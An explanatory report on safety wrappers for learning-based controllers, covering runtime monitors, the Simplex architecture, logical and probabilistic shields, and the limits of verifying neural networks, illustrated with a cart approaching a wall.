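# Shields, safety filters and runtime monitors for learning systems, and what they leave unchanged inside the learner

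## Learning controllers and what it means to keep a system safe

A controller is the part of a machine that sets what the motors, brakes or valves do next, many times a second. Engineers traditionally write it by hand from equations of motion. Increasingly they train it from data, often as a neural network, because a trained controller can handle systems whose equations are too complicated or too poorly known for a hand-written design. But training does not guarantee safety, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that strict safety and reliability requirements are often hard to meet with purely data-driven methods.

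A common way to keep a system with a learned controller safe is to leave the controller unchanged and add a safety wrapper, a separate mechanism that checks each action before it takes effect and can block, correct or replace it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, judged that this approach was becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems. It rests on two ideas from control theory, the feedback loop and the safe set.

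### The feedback loop

A simple example is a cart on a straight track that ends in a wall. The state of the system at any moment consists of the cart's distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. The controller's action is a command to speed up or slow down, and the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 5 metres per second every second (5 m/s²).

Control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the state, the controller computes an action from it, the cart moves, and a moment later the sensors measure the next state. In the usual notation,

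xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ the action, wₖ a disturbance such as a slippery patch of track, and f the physics that turns these into the next state. The controller is a rule π for choosing an action in each state, uₖ = π(xₖ), and this rule is the policy. The loop matters for safety because the policy's outputs shape its own later inputs. A program that mislabels one photograph gets the same next photograph regardless. A controller that brakes a little late meets, at the next step, a state in which it has less room to brake.

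When the policy is a neural network, its behaviour depends on a long list of numerical parameters, θ, which training adjusts. In this report, "the learner" means the component whose behaviour comes from training.

### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After every action the learner receives a number, the reward, which the designer has defined so that higher is better. Suppose the cart carries parcels to a shelf just in front of the wall: the designer might award a point for each delivery and subtract a little for every second it takes. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

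J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over everything that chance can alter, including the policy's own randomness.

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms that climb towards that maximum in small steps. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while and records the states, actions and rewards. It uses this record to estimate how the expected total would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a short way in the improving direction: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size. The algorithm doesn't need the equations of the cart. Sampled runs are enough, because a theorem expresses the gradient ∇J through the probabilities that the policy assigned to the actions it took. Roughly speaking,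 the update shifts probability from actions that led to poor totals towards actions that led to good ones.

Reinforcement learning maximizes an average score and includes no rule that the policy must never break. A designer can subtract points for hitting the wall, but depending on the size of the penalty, the policy may still score higher by crashing occasionally. Suppose a crash loses 1,000 points and driving harder gains 1 point per run. A policy that drives harder and crashes once in 2,000 runs loses an average of half a point per run to crashes, for a net gain of half a point. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such penalties are hard to weight properly and give no guarantee in operation. A more formal variant caps the expected total of a separate safety cost, but Schoellig and colleagues note that this also replaces a strict guarantee with one that holds only on average. Their table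 of methods lists the guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model of the system as "none intrinsic".

Algorithms that learn by trial and error also add randomness on purpose, because a policy that only repeats its current best guess never produces the data that would reveal a better one. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this with a standard exercise in which the learner must swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. The learner can give the cart a fixed push to the left, a fixed push to the right, or no push. With a set probability, the algorithm picks an action at random instead of the one it currently estimates to be best. The trained policy swings the pole up quickly and balances it, but during training its performance fluctuates a great deal and sometimes gets worse, partly because of the random actions.

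A bad run on a physical machine may wreck it, and methods of this kind need a very large number of runs. Engineers therefore often train in a simulator, where the program resets the cart after a bad run, and then transfer the finished policy to the hardware. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the simulator never matches the machine exactly. Some projects train on the hardware directly, or keep adjusting the policy after deployment.

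### Why a trained network is hard to verify

One could instead train the policy first and then show that it is safe. Testing alone cannot show this where safety standards are high. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

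A proof has to cover every state in a region, including those that no test visited, and the structure of neural networks makes this computationally demanding. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Once an analyst fixes which units are active, the network reduces to a set of linear constraints that a computer can handle easily. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method runs in polynomial time in the worst case. Their algorithm delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can. They used it to prove several properties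 of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore, in theory, about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a tool that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a quantity of interest over a whole box of states, instead of solving the problem exactly. Where the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the calculation, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. It can still return "unknown".

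For a controller, the network is only part of what needs verifying. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a contest between verification tools, distinguishes open-loop verification, which concerns a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, which concerns a moving system that the network steers over time. Closed-loop verification has to account for the system's physics at every step. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability and the limited range of expressible properties among the current challenges. A proof also holds for only one set of parameters, so an engineer who retrains the network has to verify it again.

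### The constraint set and the safe set

The cart's only safety rule is not to run into the wall, so it complies as long as d is at least zero. The states that violate no safety rule at the current moment make up the constraint set. Being in this set is too weak a definition of "safe" for guarding the cart.

When the cart is 8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, no controller, trained or hand-written, can prevent a crash. Even with the brakes fully on, stopping takes 2 seconds at an average speed of 5 m/s, and therefore 10 metres. The cart will reach the wall after about 1.1 seconds, still moving at about 4.5 m/s. Until then, it remains in the constraint set.

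In general the cart takes v/5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which gives a stopping distance of v²/10. It can stop in time only if

d ≥ v²/10.

At 5 m/s the cart needs 2.5 metres to stop, at 10 m/s it needs 10, and at 20 m/s it needs 40. From 8 metres away, it can stop in time only if its speed is at most about 8.9 m/s. The safe set is the set of states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system within the constraint set for ever. Here it consists of the states in which the cart has enough room to stop, and those in which it is standing still or backing away on its own side of the wall. Hobbs and colleagues derive a boundary of the same form for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle. The safe set and the constraint set differ in other systems too. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car on a bend whose steering angle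 is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be unable to avoid leaving it.

The safe set is useful because it is invariant. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts inside it stays inside it forever. It is control invariant if, from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system inside. For the cart, we need to check the edge of the set, where d = v²/10. Over a very short time t, the distance shrinks by vt. Under full braking, the speed falls by 5t, so the stopping distance v²/10 shrinks by 2v × 5t / 10, which is also vt. The distance and the stopping distance therefore stay equal until the cart comes to rest, just as it touches the wall. With any weaker braking at the edge, the cart leaves the safe set and cannot get back in before it hits the wall.

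This boundary depends on the brakes as well as the wall. Suppose the track is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance doubles to v²/5, and a cart 15 metres away at 10 m/s, which would be safe on a dry track, is now certain to crash. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. A cautious engineer might therefore use v²/5 from the start and accept slower deliveries on dry days. The resulting smaller set is also control invariant. For complicated machines, engineers often have little choice but to be this cautious, because methods for explicitly computing invariant sets scale badly to systems with many state variables, and the sets they produce may be far smaller than the largest safe one.

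### Proposed and executed actions

A safety wrapper sits between the policy and the machine. At each step, the policy outputs a proposed action. The wrapper takes that action and the current state, and outputs the executed action, which is sent to the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues call these actions the desired and actual inputs. They give the wrapper two objectives, which are to enforce safety and to keep the executed action as close to the proposed one as safety allows. While the cart is far from the wall, the executed action is the same as the proposed one.

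Suppose the controller acts ten times a second and the cart is 10.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, which is inside the safe set with half a metre to spare. The policy proposes to coast. A tenth of a second later the cart would be 9.5 metres away, still at 10 m/s, and a crash would be certain. The wrapper therefore applies full braking instead, which brings the cart to about 9.5 metres at 9.5 m/s, where it can still stop in about 9 metres. The wrapper checks the state that the action would lead to, so it corrects the policy while the wall is still a long way off. As Wabersich and colleagues note, a filter of this kind can work only from starting states within a suitable subset of the constraint set. If an engineer switched the wrapper on at 8 metres and 10 m/s, the cart would still crash, but at a lower speed.

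Wrappers differ in how they intervene. Runtime monitors switch to a simpler backup controller, shields permit only the actions a logical specification allows, and safety filters adjust a continuous command only as much as safety requires.

Engineers like the separation because they can verify the wrapper without considering how the policy works. The cart's wrapper consists of one inequality and a braking command, so a person can verify it completely. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a mechanism whose output is always verifiably safe secures the entire system, whatever the main controller is. Verifying the mechanism gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat the verification when the controller changes. They describe the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory where remote users run their own programs on small wheeled robots. Checking every program in advance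 would be too slow, so the laboratory treats each one as a black box and relies on a wrapper to prevent collisions.

In the same tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues caution that a wrapper should add to confidence in a system but does not replace the need for some confidence in the controller. A wrapper also adds cost and components that can fail, and they advise against using one where a simple controller would meet the requirements.

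This separation suggests that a sound wrapper makes the system safe but does not, by itself, change the learner. If so, a policy that proposes to coast at 10.5 metres will keep proposing it, and the cart will hit the wall on the first run after someone removes the wrapper.

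## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

When the policy proposes to coast at 10.5 metres, the cart's wrapper detects that coasting would take the cart out of the safe set, and it applies the brakes. The detecting component is a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the system is unsafe or about to become so. On its own, a monitor only raises an alarm, and a person or another mechanism has to respond in time. Aerospace engineers use the term "run time assurance" for a monitor joined to a mechanism that intervenes.

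Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016 that shows why it matters whether a safety system can act or only warn. The student pilot of an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio, but the pilot could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the jets had carried for less than two years, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

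An alarm can also come too late to act on. Many monitors in software engineering check only what a system has done so far. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a monitor makes a correction only when the next event would break the specification, which may be too late for a learning system. It would enforce the cart's constraint set instead of its safe set, and let the cart roll up to the wall before correcting it.

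### The Simplex architecture

The classic way to combine a monitor with a backup is the Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s for a problem unrelated to learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Lui Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories and defence systems install new control software without a shutdown. The usual protection against failure was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority's output. But copies share their design errors, and voting makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the system always uses the old program's output, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new program makes the system fail.

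Sha and colleagues proposed that the redundant controllers could differ as long as they all met the same requirements. These requirements cover the controllers' inputs and outputs and the state of the machine, but not the controllers' internal states, so programs that work in completely different ways can control the same machine. A neural network can therefore replace one of the controllers without any change to the scheme, and the scheme places no requirement on what happens inside the network.

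In its modern form, Simplex joins an unverified high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, to a verified backup controller. At every step:

1. The high-performance controller reads the state and proposes an action.
2. The backup controller computes its own action for the same state.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, and checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there.
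4. If it could, the decision logic sends the proposed action to the machine. Otherwise it sends the backup's action.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. Every proposed action that passes the check leads to another such state. When a proposed action fails, the backup takes over in a state it can still handle. The system therefore stays safe whatever the policy proposes, as long as the prediction is accurate and the backup works.

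Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it of a much faster one. They can still use the fast program safely if a small verified component allows it only to rearrange the items, then checks that the list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the correct command. Simplex therefore checks the state that the command would produce, and rejects the command only if that state might be unstable. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation, describes Simplex more generally as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains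 the features of the other.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex software that Boeing developed for the 777. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. To get the benefit of both, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilize it.

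This requirement restricts the high-performance controller to states that the backup can handle, however capable the controller is. Suppose the cart's backup brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², to protect the parcels. When the cart is moving at 10 m/s, the monitor must then keep it at least 20 metres from the wall, even if the policy can stop it in 10.

Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the backup or the software that connects the parts. They must also verify that the backup runs on time and works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible.

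### Two ways to decide when to switch

The monitor must check whether the backup could still save the cart if it took over in the predicted state. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit designs. In an explicit design, engineers compute the safe set in advance and the monitor checks whether the predicted state lies in it. The cart's wrapper is explicit. It rejects coasting at 10.5 metres because the predicted state, 9.5 metres at 10 m/s, breaks the rule d ≥ v²/10.

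An implicit design checks an action by simulating the backup controller, so it needs no formula for the whole safe set. The monitor starts the simulation from the same predicted state, 9.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, with the backup braking fully. After 1 second, the simulated cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. After 1.5 seconds it is 12.5 centimetres away and moving at 2.5 m/s. One step later it has gone through the wall, so the monitor rejects the action. If the real cart had been at 11.5 metres, the simulation would have started at 10.5 metres and ended after 2 seconds with the cart stopped half a metre from the wall. The monitor would then have let the cart coast.

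The simulated cart has to stay on its own side of the wall throughout and end in a state from which it can remain safe indefinitely. Without the condition on the end state, the coasting that leads to a crash would have passed a simulation of only 1.5 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of suitable end states the backup set. For a cart or a car, it can consist of standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup set may consist of circles it can fly without hitting anything, and a spacecraft's may consist of safe orbits.

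For the cart, both methods give the same answer, and the formula takes less computation. For more complicated machines, whose safe sets are hard to compute, simulating one manoeuvre is usually still feasible. Simulation is also easier to adapt when conditions change. If the track is wet, an engineer can enter a lower braking rate instead of computing a new set. However, a long prediction is more sensitive to noise and model errors. Simulation also checks only a finite number of points, so it can miss a violation between them unless the engineers use finer steps or a slightly stricter constraint. The two methods work well together because a larger precomputed backup set allows a shorter simulation.

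An implicit monitor can work with an unverified backup. If the backup fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the system can carry out the last one that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues cite a design whose backup was a neural network.

### The effect of a delay

Both calculations assume that the brakes respond at once. Suppose braking starts 0.1 seconds after the monitor calls for it, and the cart coasts until then. At 10.5 metres and 10 m/s, the monitor rejects the proposal to coast, as before, but the cart coasts another metre before braking begins. It is then 9.5 metres from the wall but needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s.

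Engineers allow for this with a buffer. A coasting cart covers a distance of 0.1v during the delay, so the monitor has to require

d ≥ v²/10 + 0.1v,

which comes to 11 metres at 10 m/s. Coasting is not the worst case, however. If the policy's last accepted command was to accelerate at 5 m/s², the cart covers 1.025 metres during the delay and reaches 10.5 m/s. It then needs another 11.025 metres to stop, which makes about 12.05 metres in total. A monitor that keeps no record of the command already on its way has to use this larger figure all the time, and will often intervene earlier than necessary. An implicit monitor can be more precise if it simulates the pending command for the first 0.1 seconds and full braking after that.

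The decision logic also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. An unlatched design returns it as soon as the monitor's check passes. If the system is close to the boundary, control may switch back and forth between the policy and the backup, which in a vehicle wears out the brakes and jolts anyone on board. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human operator giving approval. Safety filters largely avoid repeated switching because they adjust the command gradually instead of changing controllers.

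### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the system that saved the F-16 pilot, is an implicit Simplex design with a human as the high-performance controller. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it projects the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital terrain map and carries out the manoeuvre when the path comes within a buffer of the terrain. The system is latched, meaning that it holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

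The developers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This order reflected the risk that pilots would switch the system off. In a study during development, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead them to do so. To find out what pilots would consider unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The tests led to a rule that a recovery counts as free of nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

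Other requirements cover cases where the manoeuvre itself would be dangerous. The system must not start it during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an inertial navigation failure, after which a design without this protection might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple monitor and a single fixed manoeuvre can protect a fast aircraft in service. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because a trained pilot rarely comes close to hitting the ground, while a policy that pushed against the safety boundary on every flight would trigger the backup far more often. Engineers have still begun to use the same pattern for autonomous machines. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes run time assurance based on Simplex, and its second version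 also allows for safety filters.

### Monitors that watch the network

The monitors described so far watch the machine. Others watch the learned component itself, to detect when it is dealing with something unfamiliar.

Suppose the cart estimates its distance from the wall with a camera and a neural network. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the range of values each internal unit produces. During operation, a monitor raises an alarm if the current values fall outside these ranges, perhaps because a lamp has failed and the picture is darker than any in the training data. Other monitors examine the image before it reaches the network, or use a separate classifier trained on recorded good and bad cases.

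An alarm from such a monitor is a statistical warning, since the network may estimate the distance correctly from a dark image and wrongly from a familiar-looking one. Könighofer and colleagues note that the uncertainty in a network's output can be low even when its input is unlike the training data, in which case a monitor that relies on this uncertainty will miss the problem. In their assessment, these methods make learned systems safer but provide neither strict nor soft probabilistic guarantees. Like testing, the methods can often reveal failures but cannot show that there are none.

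Engineers can measure how often a monitor misses a failure or raises a false alarm, but the result depends on the cases they use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure rate of a network N as

G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

where f(x) is the correct answer for input x and O(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation. The term 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. The same sum works for a monitor, if N(x) stands for whether it raised an alarm and f(x) for whether it should have. When the operating conditions change, O changes, and so may the failure rate, although the network and the monitor are exactly as they were. An error rate measured on recorded cases is therefore least reliable in new conditions, which are the ones the monitor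 is supposed to detect.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real-world application and argue for statistical guarantees. They also list observation during operation among the criteria for safety-critical systems that contain AI.

The monitor copies the network's internal values and makes its comparison outside the network, so it changes neither those values nor the parameters θ. If the same dark image arrives again, the network will produce the same wrong distance and the monitor will raise the same alarm. The network changes only if engineers collect such cases and retrain it, a step that Bensalem and colleagues include in their development process.

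### The case for assured runtime checking

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should minimize their trust in learned components and rely on simpler systems that guard them. They call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that harmful failures will be rarer than a stated limit.

Their argument starts from the limits of testing. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is about 50 per cent. Testing alone therefore cannot support aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold. Aircraft manufacturers can still meet it because they also know how their systems work. If thoroughly examining the design makes them 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, they can use n hours without failure to support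 a prediction for about 10n more. To be confident about the first 100,000 hours in service, they need only 10,000 hours of testing, and experience in service supports the predictions for later years.

This reasoning fails for a neural network, because nobody understands its workings well enough to supply the initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore apply the claim to a conventional monitor that guards the network and is simple enough to analyse in the traditional way. Engineers cannot show that the network will act safely in every circumstance, but the monitor can check the circumstance the system is actually in.

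For this to work, the monitor needs accurate information about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the local model, which represents where things are now, from the domain model, which describes how they behave. For the cart, the local model is its distance and speed, and the domain model is the physics of braking. Engineers can often write and check the domain model by hand. Whether they can vouch for the local model depends on the sensors. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can get its position from conventional navigation equipment, so its monitor needs no machine learning. A self-driving car has to recognize pedestrians, vehicles and road signs, and usually does this with neural networks.

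If the monitor relies on such a network, it can approve an action that leads to a crash even when its check is correct. Suppose the cart is 10.5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, but its camera network reports 12 metres. The monitor calculates that coasting will leave 11 metres, one more than the cart needs to stop, and lets it coast. Coasting actually leaves 9.5 metres, which is too little to stop in, so the cart will hit the wall.

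Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, and kept changing its classification until just over a second before the collision. As a result, the object tracker never established her path. They add that developers now use better ways of combining sensors, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for these methods.

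A car can instead carry a monitor that uses conventional software to detect obstacles ahead and applies the emergency brakes. Engineers can assure such a monitor, but it is crude. It may brake hard for a harmless object, and it does nothing about side collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a compromise modelled on nuclear power stations, where a limitation system intervenes before conditions become bad enough for an emergency shutdown. In a car, a separate safety system with its own learned perception could steer around most hazards early, leaving the emergency brakes for the rest. This middle layer is only weakly assured, but engineers need to show only that it makes emergency braking rare enough to tolerate. The claim that the car is safe still rests on the conventional backup, so it holds only for hazards that the backup can detect and prevent.

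Implicit monitors have a similar problem with the domain model if engineers replace hand-written physics with a learned simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of learned models that predict the consequences of actions. It describes a hypothetical robot whose model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. The planner chooses this path, and a delay in execution may leave the robot too little room to stop by the time it responds to the obstacle. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one depends on its training data and on how well it generalizes. They also warn that a planner searching for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An implicit monitor that used the same model to simulate its backup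 could repeat the error and approve the action.

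## Shields computed from logical specifications

A Simplex monitor approves an action if one particular backup controller could recover from the result. A shield is less restrictive, because it permits an action whenever some sequence of later actions could keep the system safe. A program computes the permitted actions from a rule that the system must obey and a model of how its environment can behave. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on conventional control software.

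### From a rule to a game

Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every step from now on, X p means that p holds at the next step, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step. The cart's rule is G(¬crash).

Rules can also involve memory. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. One part of the specification reads

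G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

These are safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite number of steps. "The cart eventually reaches the shelf" is not a safety property, because a cart that has stood still for an hour may still reach the shelf later. A shield for G(¬crash) therefore allows a cart to stand still forever.

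The computation has five steps:

1. A program translates the specification into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that follows events and enters an error state when they break the rule. The tank's automaton keeps count of the seconds since the valve last changed.
2. Engineers supply a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes how the environment can respond to each action. It can leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety, but it must include everything the real environment might do. The tank's abstraction covers how fast water can flow in and out, and omits the heater, whose energy use the learner is trying to reduce.
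3. The program combines the two automata into a game. At each turn an imaginary opponent picks any response that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the specification's automaton ever enters its error state.
4. The program finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing for ever, whatever the opponent does.
5. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

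The winning region is the finite counterpart of the safe set. The program finds it by working backwards from the states that already break the rule. It adds every state in which each available action gives the opponent a way into the set collected so far, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The remaining states form the winning region. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, the search takes time proportional to the size of the game.

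The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres could flow in and none out.

### The cart, cell by cell

Building a shield for the cart starts with dividing the track into cells. The cart is n cells from the wall and has a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step the controller lowers the speed by one, holds it or raises it by one, and the cart then moves the number of cells given by its new speed. It crashes if that number is greater than n.

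The search starts from the crashes. At n = 0 with speed 2, the cart can slow down only to speed 1, and it has no cell left to move into. Every action crashes, so the state is lost even though the cart has not yet hit anything. The cart can get into this state only from n = 2, at speed 1 or 2, and in both cases it could slow down instead. The search therefore adds no further states and stops. These are the actions that remain:

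| Distance from the wall | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells or more | hold, accelerate | slow down, hold, accelerate | slow down, hold |
| 2 cells | hold, accelerate | slow down, hold | slow down |
| 1 cell | hold, accelerate | slow down, hold | slow down |
| 0 cells | hold | slow down | lost |

At n = 2 with speed 1, the shield forbids accelerating. Accelerating would take the cart exactly to the wall without a collision, but the cart would arrive at speed 2 and crash on the next step. A monitor that checked only the next move for a collision would allow it.

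So far the cart has moved exactly as commanded, which leaves the opponent no choices. Suppose the track is slippery and a moving cart may slide one cell too far. At n = 1 with speed 2, slowing down may now carry the cart two cells, so this state is lost as well. The shield then lets the cart move at speed 2 only from at least five cells away, instead of three.

### What "correct" and "minimum interference" mean

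Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct. This means that every sequence of events the learner, shield and environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof is an induction like the one for Simplex. Every winning state has a permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a winning state. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses actions, so it holds from the first random action of training.

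Minimum interference means that the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with all events so far, taking that action creates a non-zero probability of a later violation, whatever the learner does next. The real environment may differ from that one. If the model includes slides that never happen on the real track, the shield will keep forbidding the cart to accelerate to speed 2 at n = 4 and still count as minimally interfering. Making an abstraction coarser reduces performance but not safety, as long as the abstraction still includes everything that can really happen.

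A shield can work with a very coarse abstraction of the environment. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and it took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In another experiment, a network learned the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation without lowering the score. The network had to learn from the screen, but the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator, whereas a shield on a real machine has to rely on sensors.

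### Pre-shields and post-shields

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions, while a post-shield replaces the learner's proposed action if it is unsafe. At n = 2 with speed 1, a pre-shield offers "slow down" and "hold". If the learner proposes "accelerate", a post-shield executes one of those two instead.

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several popular algorithms have versions that do, and that pre-shields leave the final choice among the safe actions to the learner. A post-shield works with any algorithm and with an already trained policy.

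With a post-shield, the designer has to decide which action to substitute for an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the learner itself values most highly. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner rank actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to avoid a moving opponent. Only one of the versions they compared found the best route. It used rankings of three actions and did not punish the learner for unsafe proposals.

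Replacing actions also changes what the learner is rewarded for. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a post-shield must stay in place after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

### Probabilistic shields

A shield that treats every possible mishap as certain may leave the controller with nothing to do. If a drone's motors can fail at any moment, no flight is safe against an opponent who decides when they fail. A probabilistic shield instead gives each response of the environment a probability and permits actions whose risk is low enough. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

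risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h − 1),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. V(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of breaking the rule in the remaining h − 1 steps that any later behaviour could achieve. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action passes, it permits only the least risky ones. The horizon h is often finite, because an event with the same small probability at every step will almost certainly happen if the system runs for long enough.

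Suppose the cart has a 0.1 probability of sliding one cell too far each time it moves. If it accelerates from speed 1 at n = 4, a crash is unavoidable only if it slides on both this step and the next, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. At n = 3, a slide on this step brings it to the wall at speed 2, where it cannot avoid crashing. If it doesn't slide on this step, it can still slide into the wall on the next, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A threshold of 0.05 therefore permits accelerating at n = 4 and forbids it at n = 3. A threshold of zero forbids both, as in the game against an opponent.

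*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect of the threshold with a simulated drone that delivers packages among buildings. At each step, there is a 5 per cent chance that the wind displaces the drone. With a threshold of zero, which allowed no risk, the drone learned to fly around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone or the drone with a threshold of zero.

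A threshold of this kind limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk across decisions. Suppose the cart makes 100 deliveries and accelerates at n = 4 on each, with a 1 per cent chance of crashing each time. The shield permits every one of these accelerations, but the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

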